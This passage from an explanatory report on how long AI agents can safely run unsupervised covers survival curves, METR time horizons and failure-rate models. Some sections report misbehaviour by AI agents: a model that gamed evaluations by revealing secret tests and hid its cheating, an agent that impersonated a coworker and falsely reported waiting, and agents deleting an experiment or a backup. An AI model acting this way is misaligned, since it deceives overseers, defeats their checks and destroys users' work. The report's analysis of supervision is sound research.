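| I | 60 min | Error at minute 52 | 2 | 29% |
| J | 60 min | Lock-out ended at minute 60, no error | 1 | 29% |

Nine of ten runs survive minute 8, so the curve drops to 90%. By minute 21, runs A, B and C are no longer counted. Six of the remaining seven survive, so the curve drops to 77% (90% × 6/7). The next two drops take it to 58% (77% × 3/4) and then 29% (58% × 1/2).

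With q at 20%, NT is 21 minutes, because that is when the curve first falls to 80% or lower. NT is 8 minutes with q at 10% and 52 minutes with q at 50%. Using only the four runs that contained errors would have reduced NT at 20% from 21 minutes to 8.

Ten runs are far too few to base a decision on. The standard 95% confidence interval for the 77% estimate is about 34% to 94%. The right-hand end of the curve is even less certain, because the last drop depends on two runs.

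The method also assumes that runs which ended early would have failed at the same rate as the others. That is reasonable for runs that the lock-out cut short, but more doubtful for run E, because agents may ask for help just when they are about to go wrong. If the agent in run E would have made an error at minute 26 without an answer, the 50% figure falls from 52 minutes to 34. The right treatment of run B, which finished its job, depends on what the agent does next. If it takes another job from a queue, it is exposed to new errors, and the curve describes it well. If it does one job and stops, it cannot go wrong afterwards, so the finished run should stay in the count as error-free. In this log, that leaves the 20% figure at 21 minutes.

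Suppose that in run F the agent also deleted the forum's only backup at minute 19, while the feature it was building was correct. Run F still counts as clean on the first curve. Eight runs were still going at minute 19, so on the curve for serious harm the share free of harm drops to 7/8, or 87.5%. The curve is flat until then, but ten runs are too few to show that the first 19 minutes are safe. Even if all ten had been free of harm, the true share with harm could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible, in a corpus of about 2,500 runs. If each was in a different run, a random sample of ten runs would include none of them about three times in four. A test of practical size can therefore show that the NT for serious harm is too short, but can hardly ever show that it is long enough.

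The published curves most similar to this one are in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026). Agents could take a small reward at once or wait 20 steps for a larger one. The paper plots Kaplan–Meier curves for 84,540 runs, and agents took the early reward in 17.6% of them. The technique clearly works on agent records, but taking an early reward in a toy game is weak evidence about errors in real work.

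Zhao and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of neglect time (NT) for coding. Of their 1,794 runs, 1,184 failed, and half of the failed runs contained the decisive error by step 7, so about a third of all runs had gone wrong by then. For q at 33%, NT would be about seven steps. Those runs used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on benchmark tasks, and newer models should run longer before making such an error.

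### Timing the operator

To measure IT, the testers give the operator a second task during the lock-out, such as answering email or supervising another agent. An operator who had been watching the agent would already know what it was doing, so their IT would be unrealistically short. The testers start timing when the lock-out ends and the operator switches to the agent.

The three parts of interaction time (IT) need visible end points. Re-orientation ends when the operator can write a sentence saying what the agent has done and is doing now. Verification ends when the operator accepts the work or names a fault. Correction ends when the agent is working correctly again. In an invented example, these might take 2, 5 and 1 minutes after a 15-minute run (8 in total), and 4, 15 and 5 minutes after an hour-long run (24 in total). A plan for hourly check-ins based on the 8-minute figure would allow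 a third of the time needed.

A careless check is quick, so interaction time (IT) means little unless you also report the share of reviewer-identified errors that the operator caught. The operators in the test should also be the people who will do the job. Crandall and colleagues warn that their figures, which came from students new to the robots, apply only to operators with similar skills.

The second task can also measure trust, which is different from NT. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, had 60 people play the video game Snake while watching for a robot's mistakes. They used the participants' play as a sign of "neglect tolerance", by which they meant how willing people are to look away. People can be very willing to look away from an agent that has a short NT.

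### How the figure misleads

Reviewers miss errors, and every error they miss lengthens the measured NT. If they had missed the error in run D, the 20% figure in the invented log would have been 34 minutes instead of 21. Recording errors later than they occurred also lengthens it. If every error had been recorded ten minutes late, the 20% figure would have been 31 minutes.

Language models used as reviewers make both mistakes. The best of six that Rahman and colleagues tested pinpointed the first error in fewer than a third of long runs, though a small model they trained for the purpose did better. When the automated method in *TrajAudit* (2026) picked the wrong step, its choice was too late 81% of the time and off by 14.5 steps on average. It was least accurate on errors in the first fifth of a run, which matter most for NT. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models' accuracy at finding the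 first error was 11 to 22 percentage points lower on the longest quarter of runs. Newer models may be better, but a tester should still compare where they place the first error with human judgments on a sample of runs before relying on them.

Easy tasks inflate NT as well. Adding ten error-free half-hour jobs to the invented log would raise the 20% figure from 21 minutes to 34, although the agent would be no better at the original work. It is safer to draw a separate curve for each kind of work and use the shortest NT when the kind of work isn't known in advance.

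Idle time has the same effect, because an agent that does nothing makes no new errors. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker where some code was. It renamed its chat account to the coworker's name, sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes, but its only outside changes were the new account name and the misdirected message. Recording steps and outside changes alongside the minutes shows how much of an NT the agent spent working.

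Any change to the model or its software makes the figure obsolete. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 passed 34% of tasks with one set of agent software and 45% with another. In *SentinelBench* (2026), which tests agents that must wait for something to happen, replacing only the tool used for waiting let the same model solve 13 more tasks. Without the replacement, the agent often gave up before the event occurred. A team should therefore report an NT with the versions of the model, software and tools used to measure it. If the team updates any of them, it should go back to its older, shorter interval until it has measured again.

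## What task-length measurements say and do not say

METR's latest time horizons are long, but they do not show that an agent can be left alone for days. A horizon does not measure how long an agent can run safely, and agents do much worse on the work that companies actually give them. People might still be tempted to use horizons in place of neglect time because they already cover dozens of models.

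### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can score. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives writing a function and training a classifier as typical examples.

METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the agents. They usually make about four attempts at each task. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's estimate.

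An agent then attempts every task six times, within a limit on time and text, and the program marks each run as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task length, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. With β at 0.69, the odds halve each time the task length doubles. An invented agent with that β, which succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks, would have these chances:

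| Task length | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The agent's 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. If the same curve held for shorter tasks, the agent would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about two and a half minutes or less. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

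On tasks near the length of its 50% horizon, a model often succeeds every time or fails every time, rather than succeeding on half its attempts. METR found that GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across many models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs at a task all ended the same way, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent and had the success rate METR's curve predicts. Failure therefore depends heavily on the particular task. Running the agent again will often not help, but a team that learns which jobs its agent fails can watch those closely and let it run longer unchecked on the others.

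### Why the horizon is not a run time

METR warns against reading a horizon as a run time because the hours measure how long tasks take humans. Agents usually need less time because they take fewer actions, often write code in one go and look up less. METR does not report how long agents take because that varies greatly with the company running the model and the setup, so converting a horizon into clock time requires timing the agent separately.

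METR also scores a run only by its result. An agent that goes wrong in minute 5 and recovers gets the same score as one that never goes wrong, and a failed run gets the same score whether the error came at the start or the end. Two agents could both have a four-hour horizon even if one usually fails because it misreads the request and the other because it breaks something in the last few steps. A check-in just after the plan would help the first agent a great deal but the second hardly at all, so their neglect times would be very different despite their equal horizons.

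For the same reason, task-length measurements do not count harm done during a task. In Rahman and colleagues' study, an agent deleted an experiment and still passed.

Finally, METR's task lengths are based on how long the work takes people who are new to it. METR compares these people to a new hire or a freelancer, and says that its task lengths probably overstate how long the same job would take a professional who already knew the project. Suppose a maintainer could fix a fault in two hours, but a newcomer would need five. An agent with a four-hour horizon would seem likely to succeed to the maintainer, but METR's scale would count the fix as a five-hour job, which is beyond the agent's horizon.

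### The figures in late 2026

METR's first suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks and showed the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the January 2026 suite, which has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, up from 14. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31.

Changing the task suite changed the results even for the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of an early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell from 165 to 131 days, and the new suite gave 89 days for models since 2024. Anyone quoting a doubling time should therefore name the suite and the starting year.

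Those tasks soon became too easy for newer models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the suite had few very long tasks and that the model could complete nearly all the tasks in it. In May, METR added a warning that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

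METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November. Its new task suite, TH2, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase in a year. In January, Cotra's middle forecast for the horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

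Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because paying several experts to spend a week on each task would be expensive and some of the experts would fail. The "working week" is therefore partly an estimate, and it should carry less weight than the shorter horizons that METR based on timed attempts.

Models did much worse on the new tasks that call for judgement. In one, they had to design an evaluation that METR could use in its research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. METR still rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier, so a design can apparently pass the bar without being useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had used a related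 test, a set of conceptual arguments with ratings, when it examined Opus 5.5 before release.

One likely reason for the weakness is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well when a program can check each answer. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Such work is also harder to supervise, because a bad direction doesn't fail a test and a person checking in may see no sign of the problem for weeks. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and Matt Putz, one of its researchers, expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. An agent's time horizon on software tasks is therefore a poor reason to leave it unsupervised on such work.

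### How cheating moves the number

An automated scorer can also give an agent credit for work it never did. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it put hidden code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

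METR calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways:

| Scoring of the cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the suite can measure |

The estimates differ so much because the suite has few long tasks, and changing their scores from failure to success greatly shifts the point where the curve crosses 50%. Leaving out the cheating runs doesn't solve the problem, because METR then has no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

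METR's standard scoring is the most useful of the three for deciding how long to leave an agent alone. A company that asks for a working payment system gains nothing from code that only passes the tests. Cheating also weakens check-ins, because a person who looks only at the test results will approve the work if the agent has tampered with the tests, however often they check. And GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, so its own account of a run would not have been a reliable substitute for the test results.

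### How solid the human times are

Two re-analyses in late 2026 tested how much the horizons depend on METR's treatment of human times. METR's standard analysis takes each task length as exact, even when it comes from a couple of attempts or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried that uncertainty through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less stable. If METR's human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be 17 hours or 92 hours.

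METR counts only successful attempts, which probably makes its horizons too short. People who failed a task would presumably have needed longer than those who finished it, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Hiring people who are new to the project has the opposite effect, but nobody has shown that the two biases cancel out. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could also change the doubling time.

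Nguyen and Fithian questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. They instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on tasks not used to fit them better than the METR-style curve did on all 12 of their measures.

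Much of the improvement came from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the correction has little effect on the headline figures for current models. The flat stretch still matters when assigning short jobs, because on tasks like METR's, an agent may be only slightly more likely to succeed at 5-minute jobs than at 25-minute ones.

Extending the curve to longer tasks is riskier. The longest tasks in the data take a person about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between human time and difficulty should keep its shape beyond that. It could become steeper, or it could flatten again, in which case a jump from a one-week to a one-month horizon would reflect only a small gain in ability. They suggest checking the relationship whenever someone adds longer tasks, as METR has now done.

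Outside software, the time a task takes a human may hardly predict whether an agent will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian point to earlier studies that found a weak link between the two for video understanding and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. An agent that handles insurance claims might fail a five-minute case because the policy wording is ambiguous, then finish a two-hour case that consists of copying figures. A horizon would not help anyone decide which case to watch.

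### How agents do on real work

METR's tasks are more clearly defined than most paid work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. METR has found that agents perform substantially worse when a person judges the whole result than when scoring is automatic.

The most detailed public figures from ordinary work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, which covers the tasks that the company's researchers give to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates of the share that agents completed without human intervention:

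| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A rough calculation makes these figures comparable with METR's. With each band placed at its midpoint on a log scale, a METR-style curve through the October figures crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The March figures give about 50 minutes and 13 minutes. On these estimates, the length of task that agents finish half the time more than doubled in seven months, while the length they finish 80% of the time barely grew. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, and the 80% figures lie well below the shortest task in either band. Still, the result is a reason not to relax supervision just because the 50% horizon has grown, since a person deciding whether to walk away usually cares about the higher success rate.

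OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The agents improved more than the table suggests if researchers began giving them harder work of the same length, and less if researchers learned which jobs suit agents. The researchers' habits also affect the results, because someone who steps in early may interrupt a run that would have succeeded.

Agents' success rates varied greatly by kind of work. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without intervention 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running finished models and serving them to users. If both jobs had the same check-in schedule, humans would check the first too often or the second too rarely.

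Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* had announced that the company now had an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with the November figures, because an agent can be able to finish a three-day task and still need help with most of the half-day tasks people give it.

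Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tried agents on its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Someone would have had to review and repair the agents' work, but it could still have been useful, since an employer's standard is stricter than a passing test.

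### Whether benchmark horizons are far too long

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an author and investor, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is enormous. Naam compares horizons at 80% success, using OpenAI's report and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model and its test results, for the real-work side. By Faisal's account, Naam arrives at about 9 minutes for Google and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI.

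For the benchmark side of the comparison, Naam uses estimates of METR horizons based on Epoch Capabilities Index scores. For the same models, these estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times their real horizons. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, are 111 and 114 times the real ones. Naam also finds that the gap widened between June and October because OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

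Naam's explanation is task selection. Benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, so they leave out much of the messiness of ordinary work. But selection also affects the company data. Researchers may keep easy jobs for themselves because explaining them would take longer than doing them, or hand over speculative ones because little is lost if they fail. The two sets of tasks can differ in difficulty even when they take humans the same number of hours, and then part of the ratio reflects what people chose to delegate.

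Critics also point out that some real jobs cannot succeed, however good the agent is, because the data does not exist or the idea was wrong. If 15% of delegated jobs were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. For the invented agent in the first table, that would cut the 80% horizon from one hour to 15 minutes, with no change in the agent's ability. If 20% of jobs were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%. Impossible jobs could quite easily explain a fourfold gap, but a 33-fold or 41-fold gap would need an additional explanation.

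The conversion between scales is the weakest part of the argument. The Epoch index has no unit of time, so someone has to estimate how many hours a score represents, and Naam's ratios depend heavily on that estimate. One estimate for the best model available on 1 September is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's real horizon and 177 times Google's. Nguyen and Fithian's results add to the doubt. They found that the relationship between difficulty and human time is not a straight line even within METR's own tasks, and that it is nearly flat in the range that includes the real horizons of 9 and 16 minutes. If ordinary work has a similar flat stretch, a small change in success rates could move an 80% horizon from 9 minutes to 25.

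Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic has not published comparable figures. Such a lead would affect claims about the best agents, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare estimates for the same models.

Naam is probably right about the direction of the gap, but its size is much less certain. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, and Epoch AI's test supports this. At 50% success, and without using the Epoch index, METR's figure of a working week, or about 40 hours, is about 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated from OpenAI's October figures. That ratio is also crude, since it rests on estimated human times and OpenAI's researchers may have used several models.

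Someone choosing a check-in interval doesn't need to settle the dispute, because even the smallest of these ratios is too large for a published horizon to forecast how an agent will do on a particular company's work. A better guide is a log of the company's own jobs that records the kind of work, the time a person would have needed, and whether the agent finished correctly without help. Thirty jobs of one kind are enough to be useful. If the agent completes 24 of them, its true success rate probably lies between 63% and 90%. That range is wide, but it describes the work the agent will do. A team that also records how long each run lasted can convert the range into a failure rate per hour.

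## How to turn success rates into a failure rate over time

The simplest way to turn a success rate into a failure rate is to treat a run as a series of independent steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one wrong step makes the whole job fail, its chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For the 70 steps of the "like" button job, it is about 50%. To finish 100 steps correctly 99% of the time, the agent could get only one step in 10,000 wrong.

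The error rate for each step should count only errors that the agent never corrects, or the result will be too pessimistic. For planning, task length is a better unit than steps because it is easier to estimate beforehand.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent fails at a constant rate for every minute a person would need for the task. Its chance of success then halves each time the task grows by one 50% horizon (T50), as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life:

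chance of success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/T50)

Doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success, so an agent with a T50 of four hours would succeed on 71% of two-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks.

The model is based on the idea that a long task consists of many smaller ones, and the agent has to get all of them right. The agent's chance of completing an hour's work is the same whether the work is described as one task or as six ten-minute tasks. The model also explains why an agent that can do a day's work may fail at two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

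To find the horizon for any success rate p, set the formula equal to p and solve for t:

t = T50 × log₂(1/p)

For 80%, log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32, and for 99%, log₂(1/0.99) is 0.0145. The agent with a four-hour T50 would therefore have an 80% horizon of about 77 minutes and a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes.

### Testing the model on published horizons

METR publishes 80% horizons as well as 50% ones, so anyone can check the prediction. Ord did so for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found the prediction close enough to the published figure, given the noise in the data. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which implies an 80% horizon of a little over an hour.

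| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | just over 1 h |

The prediction is too long every time, and by more than a factor of three for the last two models. Noise in the 50% horizon alone can't explain the result for Opus 4.5, because even the bottom of METR's 95% confidence interval, 1 hour 49 minutes, would give a prediction of 35 minutes, which is still too long.

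OpenAI's October 2026 estimates for its own researchers' agents provide a newer test of the constant-failure-rate model. The agents finished an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour jobs. Four-to-eight-hour jobs are about twice as long, so the model predicts a success rate of 0.46², or 21%. OpenAI's estimate was 35%. The researchers' choice of jobs may have affected that figure, but it fits the pattern in METR's data, where success falls more gradually with task length than the model predicts. The model is therefore too optimistic about tasks shorter than the 50% horizon and too pessimistic about longer ones.

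### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

Mixing easy and hard tasks produces this pattern even if the failure rate never changes during a task. Suppose an agent does equal numbers of hard jobs, with a half-life of 30 minutes of human time, and easy jobs, with a half-life of 60 hours. Its overall success rate falls to 80% at about 22 minutes and to 50% at about 2 hours 33 minutes. From that 50% point, the half-life formula would have put the 80% horizon at 49 minutes. Hard jobs lower the success rate on short tasks, while almost all the successes on long tasks are easy jobs. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

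METR's data look like such a mixture. GPT-5 failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon on every attempt and had mixed results on another third. If it failed half its attempts at the mixed group, then two-thirds of its failures near the horizon came from tasks it never completed.

More frequent check-ins will not get tasks done that the agent never completes on its own, unless the person supplies what the agent lacks or takes over the work. An early check-in does limit the time the agent wastes on them. A team can identify these tasks by running a sample of its work several times. It should count them separately from tasks the agent sometimes completes, or it will overestimate how many failures a shorter interval would prevent.

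The way METR fits its curve also widens the gap. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and a few such failures flatten the curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The half-life formula predicts an 80% horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes from a nine-hour T50, so most of the gap disappears.

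Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR's rough correction would shorten the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and lengthen their 80% horizons by about 20%, though either change could actually be zero. The table is therefore good evidence against extrapolating from METR's 50% horizons with the formula, but weak evidence that an agent's failure rate changes as it works.

### Failure rates that rise or fall

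Hamilton (2026) allowed for such a change by fitting a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. The rate falls as a task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the constant rate. With k at 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes. That is still longer than METR's 27 minutes, but much closer than the 93 minutes predicted with a constant rate.

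If an agent's failure rate fell as it worked, it would make sense to check early and then less often, because an agent that had worked correctly for an hour would be safer to leave than one that had just started. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a horizon curve cannot establish that the rate falls within a task. A pooled curve with k below 1 could come from tasks in which the failure rate falls, stays constant or rises, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. The agent with two kinds of job would seem to have a falling failure rate, although its rate is constant on both. The low figure for humans may have a similar cause, since METR's human results pool people of different ability.

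Running each task twice can help show whether the failure rate changes within a task. If the rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task. The invented agent in the previous section succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 67% of two-hour tasks. With a constant rate, it would succeed on both runs of a one-hour task 67% of the time. If it succeeded on both 74% of the time, the failure rate would be rising within tasks. Closer agreement between runs means that tasks differ more in difficulty. Those differences then explain more of the pooled curve's gentle slope, so success on any one task must fall more steeply.

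Zhao applied this method to METR's repeated runs and found no good evidence of a falling rate. When Zhao compared runs from separate batches, which are less likely to share a temporary fault, the results suggested a rising rate for all five leading models in METR's first suite and for three of five in the January 2026 suite. But when Zhao used only the tasks in the newer suite that METR had timed people doing, none of ten leading models showed a clear rise.

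The method also assumes that the beginning of a long task is as hard as a short task, which may be false. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple arithmetic. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a chain of 48 steps. If long tasks are harder from the first step, the agent can appear to get worse over time.

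A team can avoid this assumption by checking its own runs partway through. Suppose it has an agent do 50 jobs twice each, all lasting at least an hour, and reviewers record whether each run is still correct after 30 and 60 minutes. In 30 of the 50 jobs, or 60%, both runs are correct at 30 minutes. If each job's failure rate is constant over time, about 60% of all runs should still be correct at 60 minutes, because two half-hours carry the same risk whether they come from two runs of a job or one. If the share is much lower, the rate probably rises in at least some jobs, and if it is much higher, the rate probably falls in some. With only 50 jobs, a gap of a few percentage points could be chance.

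Until a team has such data, it can reasonably assume a constant failure rate, so it should not lengthen the interval between check-ins just because the first hour went well.

### From task length to run time

A failure rate based on METR's horizons is a rate per hour of human work, so a team has to convert it to clock time using the agent's speed. That speed is the time a person would need divided by the time the agent takes. For the "like" button job, it is 7.5 (3 hours divided by 24 minutes).

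run time = task length / speed

The invented agent has an 80% horizon of one hour and a 50% horizon of four hours. At 7.5 times human speed, these become 8 minutes and 32 minutes of run time. If the success rate falls to 80% in 8 minutes, the failure rate is about 2.8% per minute. If it falls to 50% in 32 minutes, the failure rate is about 2.1% per minute. The two rates would be equal if the half-life model fitted exactly. The rate from the 80% horizon is better for planning check-ins, because few people would wait until the agent was as likely as not to have failed.

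The 8 minutes may be far off. METR found that 80% of expert estimates of task length were within a factor of four of its best estimate of the true length. If the 3 hours for the "like" button is an estimate, the agent could be anywhere from about 2 to 30 times as fast as a person, and the 8 minutes could be anywhere from 2 to 32. Averaging the speed over 16 jobs would reduce that factor of four to about 1.4, provided the errors are independent.

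The horizon estimate also has its own error. Combining the averaged speed with ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for consistent errors in METR's human times gives a range of about 3 to 20 minutes. This range doesn't account for the difference between benchmark tasks and the team's own work, which may be larger than either error.

A team that uses its own log for both the horizon and the speed avoids some of these errors. If its engineers overestimate every job by half, both figures are too high by the same proportion and the error cancels out. It is better still to skip the conversion and count failures against clock time:

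failure rate = runs with an uncorrected error / total minutes before an error or the end of the run

The invented log of ten forum runs, used earlier to draw a survival curve, contains four errors in 303 minutes, or 1.3% per minute. At that constant rate, neglect time would be 17 minutes with the limit at 20% of runs and 53 minutes with the limit at 50%. The survival curve gave 21 and 52 minutes, so a constant rate describes this log fairly well. But with only four errors, the true rate could be from about 0.4% to 3.4% per minute.

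### Why 99% horizons are hardly measured

A person who leaves an agent alone with important work would want a 99% horizon, but METR does not publish one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, reports that its data could not support a confident estimate even at 95%. If an agent completes 300 separate tasks of similar length without failing, that shows only that it probably fails on fewer than 1% of such tasks. METR's January 2026 suite has fewer than 300 tasks, ranging in length from seconds to more than a day.

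Extrapolating from lower success rates doesn't solve the problem, because curves that agree at moderate success rates diverge at very high and very low ones. For Opus 4.5, the half-life formula gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. METR's type of curve, drawn through the model's 50% and 80% horizons, gives about seven seconds. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does, though both fit the data about equally well. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing between the curves at failure rates near one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 tasks.

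Failures on trivial tasks make very high reliability even harder to estimate. In one of its alternative fits, METR capped success at 99.5% for even the shortest tasks, because research suggests that people fail 0.5% to 1% of their attempts at trivial tasks. Under the half-life model, a cap of 99.5% would halve the 99% horizon. With a cap of 99%, no task would be short enough to reach 99%, and even constant check-ins could not raise the agent's unaided success rate above that. A team that needs such high reliability has to test hundreds of its own short jobs or have someone check each result before anyone relies on it.

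## What goes wrong in long unattended runs

Using a constant failure rate means assuming that one mistake does not make the next more likely. If that is wrong, a late check-in leaves more to repair than the rate implies. A mistake can also spoil later work that is otherwise sound, as when the agent in the "like" button job builds working pages on top of a faulty click counter. The person who returns then has one fault to fix and some work to redo. If the mistake has also made the agent more error-prone, there will be several unrelated faults to find.

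### Whether one mistake makes the next more likely

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. Each model had a list of common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, it received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns.

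Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model added the right number to its current total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy still fell as the run went on, which could have been due to the length of the conversation or the mistakes in it. To find out, they replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect when all the earlier answers were correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They argue that it happens because developers train models largely to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a string of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation.

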